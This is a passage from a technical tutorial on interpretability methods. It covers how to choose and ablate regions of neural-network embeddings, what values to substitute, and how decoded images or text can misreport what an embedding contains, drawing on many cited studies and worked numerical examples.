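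Under those assumptions, vectors should lie close together within a correctly chosen region. Suppose shape and colour can each be −1, 0 or 1, and take one image for each of the nine combinations. In both z_1 and z_2, every image has the same value as two others, so the distance to its nearest neighbour is zero. In the rotated numbers w_1 and w_2, four of the eighteen values have no match, and their nearest neighbours are 0.71 away. Minimising these distances therefore recovers the original axes.

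The method learns a rotation R that minimises the distance from each vector to its nearest neighbour, summed over all regions. It starts with small regions of equal size (32 dimensions in GPT-2 Small) and merges any two whose mutual information stays too high. If the embedding had a standard normal distribution, every rotation would give the same distances on average, so the method would have no basis for choosing one. The exclusive groups provide the extra structure that the impossibility theorem requires.

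Huang and Hahn tested the regions on tasks for which earlier work had identified the layer where GPT-2 Small stores particular information. One task is to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They overwrote one region at a time with its contents from the same sentence with 1732 changed to 1701, and measured how much the probability of a valid year fell. Overwriting one region lowered it by 29.7 percentage points, while overwriting the next most important lowered it by 5.4. The most important region had only 8% of the dimensions and 4% of the variance. Overwriting another region with six times as much variance lowered the probability by less than a percentage point.

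Across five such tests, they used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was in a single region (0 if all regions matter equally, close to 1 if only one matters). They also computed it after dividing each region's effect by its number of dimensions and by its variance, because a very large region, or one with most of the variance, could otherwise score well by containing a little of every kind of information.

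| How the regions were chosen | Average concentration |
|---|---|
| Groups of plain coordinates | 0.21 |
| The same groups after a random rotation | 0.21 |
| Principal components (two orderings) | 0.32 and 0.38 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Learned partition | 0.71 |

In GPT-2 Small, plain coordinates did no better than a random rotation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model, many groups of plain coordinates were already fairly independent of one another, so whether plain coordinates are special depends on the network.

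The score of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same five tests. The worst setting scored 0.52, which is still far above the random rotation's score but below the best result for clusters of sparse features.

The preimages described in the previous section gave several regions clear meanings, such as the previous word or the position in the text. But the regions do not correspond one-to-one with attributes. Of the eleven regions in one layer, five held slightly different versions of the nearby words. Another encoded the repetition of an uncommon word if there was one, and otherwise the current word, so zeroing it would remove different information from different sentences. Two of the eleven had no clear interpretation, nor did four of the thirteen in a later layer. Such regions can still matter, since a similarly unclear region in a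 layer between these two had the largest effect in one of the tests.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an embedding h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ a_i d_i.

Each direction d_i is called a feature, and a_i measures how strongly it is active. Training penalises the sum of the activations, so only a few features are active for any one input. This assumes that each input has only a few of the many possible properties. To remove a property, the analyst sets the corresponding a_i to zero and rebuilds the embedding from the remaining features.

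*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes such a network, PatchSAE, built for CLIP's image encoder. PatchSAE expands each patch's 768 numbers into 49,152 features, some of which have recognisable meanings, such as a dog's nose or the printed word "MILK". For each class of image, the researchers found the features most often active. They then switched off either these features or all the others, and measured how well CLIP still classified the images.

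Switching off a class's own features reduced accuracy sharply. Switching off equally many random features, or features common to the whole data set, had little effect until the number was large. Rebuilding the embeddings lowered CLIP's accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82% even with every feature on, so 64.82% is the right baseline for judging an edit. With every feature off, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

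Random features are a weak control because most features are inactive on any given image, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. The features common to the whole data set are a better comparison because they are often active. A stricter control would draw random features from those active on the same image, with activations of similar size.

Masking a feature also leaves part of the embedding along that feature's direction, because directions in the dictionary overlap. Suppose d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.5, 0.87) are both active with strength 1. Their sum is (1.5, 0.87), and masking the first feature leaves (0.5, 0.87), which keeps a third of the original component along d_1. Subtracting the whole component along d_1 would leave nothing in that direction, but would also remove part of the second feature.

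Lim and colleagues measured classifications and did not decode the edited embeddings into images. More recent work makes such edits inside image generators, where the rest of the generator decodes the result. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) changes features in Stable Diffusion's text encoder and compares the resulting pictures. *SAEdit* (2025) uses sparse features to edit images gradually, and *D-Scope* (2026) edits the generator's internal activations for parts of the picture.

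Labels can also help in choosing a region. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) assigns blocks of features to named concepts during training. In its examples, swapping the dark-hair block for the blond-hair block changes the hair of a girl on horseback or in a boat. Without labels, the features may depend on the random seed used for training. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes testing this by training several sparse autoencoders from different seeds, matching their features, and checking whether removing matched features has the same effect. Its controls include autoencoders whose directions stay frozen at their random starting values and deliberately mismatched features.

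### Comparing the region with a random one

An analyst can test whether a region is special by removing random regions of the same size and comparing the effects. But removing a random region usually removes much less of the embedding than removing the chosen one. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a short proof that a random region with m of n dimensions contains, on average, a fraction m/n of the variance. The projection onto a region is VVᵀ, and its average over all such regions is the same in every direction, so the average equals cI for some constant c. The diagonal entries of VVᵀ always sum to m and those of cI sum to cn, so c = m/n.

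Regions that analysts choose tend to contain much more of the variance than random ones. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a single learned direction held between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five embeddings, compared with averages of 0.049% to 0.259% for random directions. Removing the learned direction could therefore do more damage simply because it removes more variance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own control, which matches the number of dimensions but not the share of the activation removed.

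An analyst can match a random direction to the chosen one in both size and variance. Suppose the chosen direction holds 4% of the variance in an embedding of 768 numbers. A random direction holds about 0.13% on average, so removing as much variance would take about 31 of them. The analyst can instead draw one random direction from the space spanned by the principal components with the most variance. If the top 20 components hold 80% of the variance, a random direction in that space holds 4% on average. For an edit that writes zeros, it is better to match average squared length than variance, because a region can hold a large constant value with hardly any variance.

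One random region is not enough for comparison, because the effects of removing random regions differ widely. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) zeroed 140 channels that responded to visual illusions, reducing the measured response by 43.8%. Zeroing 500 random sets of 140 channels reduced it by 4.7% on average, but 95% of the sets fell between a 21.4% increase and a 28.2% reduction. A single random set could therefore have made the chosen channels look barely special, or far more special than they are. The published z-score of 2.70 fits a reduction of about 39% better than one of 43.8%, but both figures are well outside the 95% range.

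If k of N random regions have at least as large an effect as the chosen one, the p-value is (k + 1) / (N + 1), the formula in *Refit the Probe* (2026). With 500 random regions, the p-value can be as low as 0.002. If the decoder is too slow to test that many, 19 is the smallest number that can give a p-value of 0.05.

To test a region for colour, the analyst should count changes in both colour and shape in the decoded images. Zeroing the region should change colour more than nearly all the matched random regions do, and should change shape no more than they do. The clothed dog would need a similar test, in which the analyst zeroes random sets of the coordinates active in that photograph, removes the same squared length each time, and counts how often clothes remain without a dog.

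A region can pass and still hold only part of the information. *Refit the Probe* argues that deleting one direction does not test whether a model depends on the information, since other directions may carry it too. The paper instead trains a probe, deletes the direction it uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. At each stage, it compares the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions. To produce a null-sample without colour, an analyst can use the same loop to collect directions to remove until a new probe can no longer predict colour.

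## Choosing what to put in its place

After choosing a region, an analyst has to replace its values with something, because the decoder needs a complete embedding. Zero is the usual choice, but it isn't necessarily neutral for a network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out about language models. The problem is easiest to see with pixels. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) tests whether models that estimate heart function from ultrasound use the part of the image that shows the ventricle. Zeroing those pixels would leave a black patch, which might itself affect a model's output. The paper therefore fills the area with pixel values drawn from the rest of the scan. It also makes the same substitution in another area of equal size, to measure how much any substitution disturbs the model.

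### Six replacements

In the toy embedding from the first section, z_1 holds shape, z_2 holds colour, and the image (9, 1, 8) encodes to (2, 1). Suppose z_2 averages 0.5 over the whole data set (a redness of 6.5) but 0.8 among images of this shape (a redness of 7.4). An analyst could replace the image's z_2 value in six ways.

| Written over z_2 | Decoded output | What an analyst can learn from it |
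|---|---|---|
| Zero | (9, 1, 5) | How this colour differs from whatever zero stands for |
| The mean, 0.5 | (9, 1, 6.5) | How this colour differs from the average |
| Random draws from the data, such as −1, 0.4 and 1.2 | (9, 1, 2), (9, 1, 6.2), (9, 1, 8.6) | What stays fixed whatever the region contains |
| The value from a chosen image, −1 | (9, 1, 2) | How this image would look with that image's colour |
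| The mean for images of this shape, 0.8 | (9, 1, 7.4) | What the colour number adds to what the shape already suggests |
| The constant with the lowest squared error, 0.5 | (9, 1, 6.5) | The least change, on average, that losing the region can cause |

A mean can be a value that no input has. If every image were either very red or hardly red, no image would have the average tint, so the decoder would never have received it in training.

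Random draws avoid this problem, but each draw removes the old information and adds new information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the removal deletion and the addition spoofing. In their example, a model has to tell two inputs apart using one component alone. If the component's information disappears, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. A null-sample made from one draw similarly shows the donor's colour, so an analyst needs several draws and should interpret only what they have in common.

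In a sparse embedding, where most numbers are zero for any one input, a random draw can also switch on features that were off. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares three rules for drawing the replacements. The first replaces every value, the second leaves zeros alone and draws only positive values, and the third also matches the position in the text. One summary score for the 50 highest-ranked features in GPT-2 was 4% under the first rule, 83% under the second and 87% under the third. A researcher who uses random draws therefore needs to report which rule produced them.

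Replacement values taken from a chosen input suit a specific question, such as what one dog would look like in another dog's clothes. Apart from the feature being tested, the chosen input should differ from the original as little as possible.

Replacing a region with its mean given the kept region makes the edited embedding look ordinary, but it also puts back whatever the kept region predicts. If shape determined colour exactly, this replacement would reproduce the original colour, and the null-sample would match the reconstruction even though the decoder takes colour entirely from z_2. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so this could easily happen in a real network. The method is also a poor way to remove gender from a portrait, because the replacement will reflect any traces of gender that remain in z_u.

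### Neutral between two groups

When an attribute has two values, the neutral replacement is the midpoint between them, which may be neither zero nor the mean. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how to calculate how far a replacement is from neutral. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. If such a neuron has the value a for one statement and a′ for its partner, with midpoint m, then writing in the value v amounts to a dose of

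λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose a neuron is at 3 for a true statement and at 5 for its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(5 − 3) = 4, which makes the signal for "true" four times as strong instead of removing it.

Using the mean over a balanced set of statements as the replacement gives a dose of zero on average. But when the two values in a pair are close together, even a small distance from their midpoint is a large dose, and Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1. A replacement drawn at random from a balanced set is about equally likely to produce no change or a full swap.

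The same arithmetic applies to gender in portraits. In the 2020 invertible network, zero is approximately the mean over the representative set. If 60% of those portraits showed women, the mean would be a fifth of the way from the midpoint between the men's and women's averages to the women's average, and the null-samples might look slightly feminine. Using that midpoint instead of zero would correct this.

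### When zero is a fair choice

Zero is a fair replacement if it is an ordinary value for the region and the region is independent of the rest of the embedding. Without independence, a value that is ordinary for the region can still be unusual given the values in the rest of the embedding.

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, each with a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. When the first number is 2, the second has a mean of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Although the second number is most often near zero across the whole data set, zero is 1.6 / 0.6 ≈ 2.7 standard deviations below the mean for these inputs, and only about 0.4% of them have a second number that low. The decoder has rarely received the pair (2, 0), so its output for that pair is less reliable. If the two numbers were independent, the second would have a mean of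 zero whatever the first was.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved a related result about swapping values between inputs. Swapping coordinates between two embeddings that real inputs produce is guaranteed to give another such embedding only if the set of these embeddings includes every combination of the values its coordinates can take. A disc of radius 1 doesn't meet this condition. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, 1) make (1, 1), which is outside. The same argument works for swapping whole regions. The condition is weaker than independence because it concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. The two correlated numbers above meet it, since a normal distribution rules out no combination.

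Kehrenberg and colleagues try to meet both conditions by training their invertible network to favour independent standard normal numbers. Even with a perfect fit, the effect of writing zeros depends on how many numbers the analyst replaces. The following calculation uses the intended distribution, not measurements of the trained network.

A portrait's embedding has 12,288 numbers. The square of a standard normal number has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The embedding's squared length is the sum of the squares of its numbers, so it has a mean of 12,288 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 12,288) ≈ 157. Nearly every real embedding would therefore have a squared length within a few hundred of 12,288, although each number is most often near zero.

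| Edit, with 10 numbers in z_b | Expected squared length | Shift, in spreads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12,288 | 0 |
| Zero z_b, which gives x_u | 12,278 | 0.06 |
| Zero z_u, which gives x_b | 10 | 78 |

For a given portrait, the null-sample x_u is therefore more trustworthy than x_b. The embedding behind x_u has an ordinary length, but the one behind x_b is far shorter than any a real portrait would produce, as is the all-zero embedding. The decoder may still produce a sensible picture from such a short embedding, but nothing in its training guarantees that.

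The analyst can better see what z_b contributes by keeping it, filling z_u with several draws of standard normal random numbers and decoding each result. The analyst can then repeat this with the z_b of another portrait and the same random numbers. Any difference between the two sets of pictures comes from z_b.

Checking the total length is also not enough. Ten standard normal numbers have a squared length below 1 less than once in 5,000 draws, so ten zeros together are unusual for z_b, even though zero is an ordinary value for each entry. If the decoder is sensitive to the overall size of z_b, x_u could be unreliable too.

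The conditional autoencoder fails the first condition because its decoder never receives the code (0, 0) in training. The decoder's first layer multiplies the code by weights, so the gender codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each add a vector to the layer's output. We can write these vectors as c + d and c − d, where c is the part they share and d is half their difference. Setting the code to (0, 0) removes d, as intended, but also removes c, which was present for every training image. The code (½, ½) would remove only d. It never occurs in training either, but it is halfway between two codes that do.

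Someone who can retrain the model could give the decoder (0, 0) for a random tenth of the training images, so that it learns what to produce without a label. Li and Janson discuss dropout, a general version of this remedy that sets random components to zero throughout training. Zero then does indicate missing information. But dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to tell where anything is encoded.

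### The constant with the lowest loss

Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, is to search for the best constant. Let M(x) be a model's output for an input x, and let M_A(x, a) be its output when a replaces the value of component A. The optimal constant is

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))],

where L measures how far the edited output is from the original one. They find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

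Li and Janson call a replacement total if it is independent of the input. Zero, the mean, any other constant and a random draw from the data are all total, but the mean given the kept region is not. The optimal constant, a*, has the lowest expected loss of any total replacement. To see why, let r(a) be the expected loss when the constant a replaces the component. If the replacement is random but independent of the input, its expected loss is the average of r(a) over the draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum, r(a*). Any loss above r(a*) cannot come from missing information, because a* contains no information about the input either. Li and Janson therefore attribute the excess to spoofing.

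They measured these losses in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss with the optimal constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero, 33.0% of the loss with the mean and 17.7% of the loss with random draws. By their reasoning, spoofing caused almost nine tenths of the loss from writing zero.

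They also compared each method with a replacement tailored to the task, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names. The optimal constant gave the most similar ranking of components, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for both the mean and random draws, and 0.59 for zero. In another test, they kept only 1,000 of the model's internal connections and replaced the rest. The best subnetwork with optimal constants had 62% lower loss than the best one with means, and 88% lower loss than the best one with random draws.

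A low loss doesn't guarantee that the model is working as it normally does. Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimised constants may elicit mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task.

A more basic difficulty for null-sampling is that the natural loss compares the null-sample with the ordinary reconstruction, so minimising it makes the two pictures as similar as possible, while the analyst wants to see how they differ. Suppose that 60% of the toy images have a redness of 8 and the rest have a redness of 2. The constant that minimises squared error gives a redness of 5.6, so every image changes colour. The constant that minimises absolute error gives a redness of 8, so 60% of the images do not change. An analyst who looked only at those images would conclude that the decoder gets no colour information from the region.

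Optimising the constant for a classifier's predictions instead of the picture can also leave it outside the range of values that the decoder received in training. Optimal ablation is therefore good for measuring how much a model depends on a region, but the mean or a set of random draws usually produces a more informative picture.

### How much the choice changes results

The largest recent difference between replacement methods comes from image models. Some vision transformers have registers, extra vectors that do not correspond to any patch of the image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports that setting the registers to zero reduced classification accuracy by up to 36.6 percentage points. Replacing them with their mean, with noise or with registers from other images kept results within about one point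 of the original, even though these replacements altered the models' internal representations. The models evidently needed plausible values in the registers, but not the values for that particular image.

In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) also found that zeros did more damage than means when they removed the parts of GPT-2 Small not needed for completing acronyms. With zeros, they could make the model at most about 20% smaller before its accuracy collapsed. With means, a model 33% smaller still completed every test acronym correctly. They think zeros are more likely to give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive.

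*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that the choice between zeros and means matters more when average activations are far from zero. In most of the language models it covers, the averages are almost exactly zero, and the damage from replacing activations with zeros had a correlation of at least 0.988 with the damage from replacing them with means. In GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.54. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the five attention heads most important for mathematics problems lowered performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means.

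Zero can also be the least disruptive replacement. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that kept only the parts of a model identified as necessary for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction was preserved in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with values from other inputs. So an analyst can't assume that replacing a region with zeros always exaggerates its importance.

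A better experimental design can make results depend less on the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components, which take over when others fail. Ranking components by the effect of removing each one alone gave scores from 0.603 when zeros were the replacement to 0.753 with means, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's conditional method gave scores from 0.941 to 0.974 across four kinds of replacement.

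These studies measured predictions rather than decoded images, but the same comparison is easy to make with a decoder. For each embedding, an analyst can replace the region with zeros, with its mean and with a dozen random draws, decode each version, and count the changes in each attribute. If glasses disappear with zeros but usually remain with the mean and the random draws, the zeros probably caused the change.

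## How a decoded image can misreport the embedding

An analyst can draw the wrong conclusion from a null-sample even when the region is well chosen and the replacement value is ordinary. The decoder may add details that the embedding does not contain, or fail to show details that it does. The embedding may store an attribute twice, or in a combination of two regions that are uninformative separately. In an invertible network, rounding errors alone can corrupt the decoded image.

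### Details the decoder fills in

If an analyst zeroes the region that encodes hair, a decoder trained to make realistic pictures will still draw some, because portraits usually have to show some kind of hair. It will tend to draw whatever hair usually goes with the rest of the face. The null-sample may then show long hair on a woman, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the kept region stores hair length. A decoder trained on squared error is less misleading because it blurs the possible hairstyles together.

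Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on brain scans, where the signal is weak and the decoders are powerful. Researchers predict image features from a volunteer's brain activity, and a diffusion model turns those features into a picture meant to show what the volunteer saw. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) examined two such methods. The pictures were plausible and had roughly the right subject, but they did not accurately show what the volunteer had seen, partly because the generators could not faithfully recover the original photographs even from the photographs' own features. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of the field, as the information from the brain falls towards zero, the output becomes the generator's typical image for the category the system inferred, but stays just as sharp.

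Common scores can miss this problem. In a pairwise identification test, the scorer decides which of two photographs a reconstruction came from. Suppose the photographs fall into 20 equally common categories and the decoder recovers only the category. Two random photographs belong to different categories 95% of the time, so this decoder scores 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5%. If both photographs always came from the same category, it would score 50%.

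A score can also be circular. In an example from *Phantom Evidence* (2026), the decoder worked from CLIP features, and the identification test also compared images by their CLIP features. The reconstructions differed substantially from the photographs, and their pixel correlation was near chance, but the test still picked the right photograph about 75% of the time. A high score on such a test shows that the picture fits the features, but not that it resembles the input.

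Text decoders also fill in details, including the natural language autoencoders introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split the autoencoders' descriptions into claims and check each one against the source text. For the four systems Anthropic has released, the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. In one example, the source text gave the real name behind a stage name. The description correctly indicated that the text was about somebody's real name, but gave several wrong names.

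The descriptions were still useful. A reader model given only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also compared each description with that of a very similar text that had a different answer, such as one in which Bob lends Alice a book instead of Alice lending one to Bob. During training, the descriptions became better at separating such pairs, so they gained specific information even as they gained unsupported claims.

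A claim that the text doesn't support may still accurately describe the activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* doesn't call implausible claims false, because an outsider can't rule out that the model's computation involves them. But unsupported claims aren't reliable evidence of what the input contained.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes another test of text decoders, which used invented people with made-up countries, foods and games. The researchers taught these facts to the decoder but not to the model under study, then asked the decoder about that model's activations. A faithful decoder would get every answer wrong, because the model had never learned the facts. Two decoding methods were right between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the question. Presumably the decoder recovered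 the person's name from the activation and answered from what it had been taught. When only the model under study had learned the facts, both methods scored zero on every question.

### Testing for fill-in

Decoding the same embedding many times shows which details vary, in text as well as images. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests oracles that try to name a secret word from a model's activations. For free-text answers, the share of twenty samples that agreed was the best-calibrated measure of confidence. The oracle's stated confidence was not a useful signal. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer, but agreement between samples was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

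Checking whether samples agree can't reveal that a detail came from the decoder if the decoder adds it for every embedding, and agreement means little unless the analyst keeps all the samples. *Seeing Without Seeing* reports that researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best result. If each random picture has a one in twenty chance of looking right, at least one of fifty will look right 92% of the time.

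Re-encoding a decoded picture, which Bordes and colleagues did to rank their samples, shows whether the picture fits the embedding. It can't detect an added detail that the encoder ignores. For the toy embedding (2, 1), a decoder might return (8, 0, 8) or (10, 2, 8), and both re-encode to (2, 1), even though the brightness came from the decoder. To test a particular detail, the analyst can change it in the picture and re-encode. If the embedding stays the same, the detail did not come from the embedding.

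The results for text decoders confirm that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true details. When Lek and colleagues retrained the autoencoders on three models, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. A reconstruction score can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly rules out up and down leaves two opposite directions, whose average is zero. The best single guess is therefore still zero, with the same expected error as without the description. Lek and colleagues replaced the single guess with a diffusion model of all the activations that fit a description. This kept substantial gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

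It helps to check how well any decoder scores without useful information from the embedding. The analyst can do this by shuffling the embeddings, so that each decoded picture is compared with the wrong input, and repeating the scoring. Any score that remains comes from the decoder and the test. For a text decoder, the analyst should also give an ordinary language model the input text and ask it the same questions. When Li and colleagues did this on six kinds of factual question, Llama 3 averaged 0.64 from the text alone, matching the better of the two decoding methods that used the activations.

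Training a decoder on a random encoder tests whether the encoder's training is responsible for what appears in the decoded images. An untrained network can preserve a lot of information about its input. When Bordes and colleagues decoded a photograph of the Earth from a supervised and a self-supervised network, they also decoded it from a randomly initialised one. If a decoder can recover the background from an untrained encoder, recovering it from a trained encoder is no evidence that training taught the encoder to record it.

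In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show why this control is worth running. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well for interpretability as those from the trained models. The scores did not capture that features of the random copies tended to respond to only one or a few distinct words, while those of the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers.

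### An attribute stored twice

Suppose an embedding stores colour, c, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue, in two noisy copies:

z_1 = c + n_1, z_2 = c + n_2,

where the noise terms are independent of each other and of c, with mean zero and variance 0.1. The linear decoder with the lowest squared error gives both copies the same weight, 1 / (2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.476. Its average output for an image of colour c is 2 × 0.476c ≈ 0.95c.

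With one copy set to zero, the output falls to 0.48c. A decoder retrained on the remaining copy alone gives it a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.1) and returns 0.91c, almost as much as the original. If the noise is normal, the sign of either copy predicts the colour correctly 99.9% of the time. An analyst who saw only the colour fade to half its strength might wrongly conclude that each copy holds half of the information.

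Zeroing both copies reduces the output to zero, and this drop equals the sum of the drops from zeroing each copy alone. The same would happen if each held a different half of the information, so this test cannot detect the redundancy. Only a decoder or probe trained on one copy can show that the copy is nearly sufficient by itself.

Redundancy can make a region look empty even though it encodes the colour. If the decoder paints the image pure red when z_1 + z_2 is positive and pure blue otherwise, zeroing either copy almost never changes the picture. With the linear decoder, a less reliable copy can also look nearly empty. If the noise in z_2 had variance 1 instead of 0.1, the best weights would be 0.83 for z_1 and 0.08 for z_2. Zeroing z_2 would then reduce the colour only from 0.92c to 0.83c, although z_2 alone would still predict the colour correctly 84% of the time.

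Real embeddings can be highly redundant. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added random noise to the features of several networks, then searched for an input whose features matched the noisy ones. They measured changes by correlation distance (one minus the correlation). In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they could move the features by 0.7 and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original. By their formula, noise that moves the features this far has about ten times the variance of the features.

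The network was only partly responsible for this robustness. The search used an untrained image-generating network that favours smooth, natural-looking pictures, which can remove some noise by itself. Onoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with noisy pixels instead of noisy features. The largest displacement that still allowed recovery was 0.32 for pixels, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for the early and middle layers they tabulated and only 0.11 for the deepest layer in the table. Embeddings are often taken from late layers, so the figure of 0.7 does not apply to every embedding an analyst might edit.

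Onoo and colleagues used Gaussian noise rather than zeroing regions, and the two edits can remove different information. If all the coordinates have mean zero and equal variance, zeroing a fraction p of them gives a correlation distance of about 1 − √(1 − p), so an analyst would have to zero 91% of them to reach a distance of 0.7. But independent noise tends to average out when many coordinates carry the same detail, whereas zeroing a region destroys everything stored only there. Zeroing a small region could therefore matter a great deal if it holds the only copy of a detail, even in a layer that tolerates heavy noise. The experiment makes redundancy likely in the earlier layers but does not show whether a given attribute is also stored outside a given region.

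### An attribute stored in a combination

The opposite problem arises when neither region alone holds the attribute, as in the earlier code with z_u = y · s. Let u and v each be 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let the colour be their product, c = u · v. A decoder that multiplies the two numbers recovers the colour exactly. Setting either number to zero makes the output zero, so the colour disappears from both null-samples and both regions seem to hold all of it, even though neither number alone predicts the colour better than chance.

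Balunović and colleagues use a similar case to motivate their method for hiding a group attribute. Each example has two numbers, x_1 and x_2. In both groups, x_1 is near 3 or −3, but x_2 is usually near 3 for one group and near −3 for the other. The target is whether the two numbers have the same sign. Zeroing x_2 would hide the group but make the target unpredictable, because x_1 alone does not determine it. They instead multiply both numbers by −1 for the second group. The sign of the first number then gives the target, and the result contains no information about the group.

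An analyst can distinguish these cases by training probes on each region alone and on both together. The table compares three ways of storing colour in regions A and B. The first two rows use a noise variance of 0.1 and the best linear decoder, and the last uses the product without noise.

| Where the colour is | Output with A zeroed | Output with B zeroed | Probe on A | Probe on B | Probe on both |
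|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A only | 0 | 0.91c | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| One copy in each | 0.48c | 0.48c | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| In the product of A and B | 0 | 0 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

The probe on both regions has to be non-linear, because a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations of u and v correctly. It would therefore score at most 75% on an attribute that the embedding encodes perfectly.

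### Attributes that nobody can see

A null-sample may look neutral even though the kept region, z_u, still predicts an attribute such as gender. If the network is invertible, encoding the null-sample returns [z_u, 0], so its pixels contain everything in z_u, including any trace of gender too faint for a person to notice. Other decoders may lose that trace altogether, so training the probe on z_u is safer than training it on the images.

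The adversary's own accuracy can't replace a new probe, because the embedding may still encode an attribute that the adversary fails to predict. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race. The race labels were estimated automatically from location and wording, and the data were balanced, so chance accuracy was 50%. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was 49.0% accurate, and the attribute seemed to be gone. But a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the finished embeddings, reached 56.0%, which is 12 standard errors above chance with 10,000 test tweets.

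They found the same pattern with other tasks and attributes. In each case the adversary had ended near 50%.

| Task and hidden attribute | New classifier, encoder trained without an adversary | New classifier, encoder trained with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions of other users, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions of other users, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions of other users, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

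Adversarial training removed more than half of the above-chance accuracy in the first row but only about a sixth of it for gender. The leak was also larger on new data, where the new classifier predicted race with 59.7% accuracy on tweets not used to train the encoder. An analyst should therefore test the probe on inputs that the encoder was not trained on.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by making it larger, giving it more weight and using several adversaries at once. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely. Periodically restarting the adversary brought no further improvement. Kehrenberg and colleagues use several adversaries with random restarts for their image networks, so these results are a reason to test their kept region with new probes too. The evidence is indirect because Elazar and Goldberg worked with short texts and a different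 kind of encoder.

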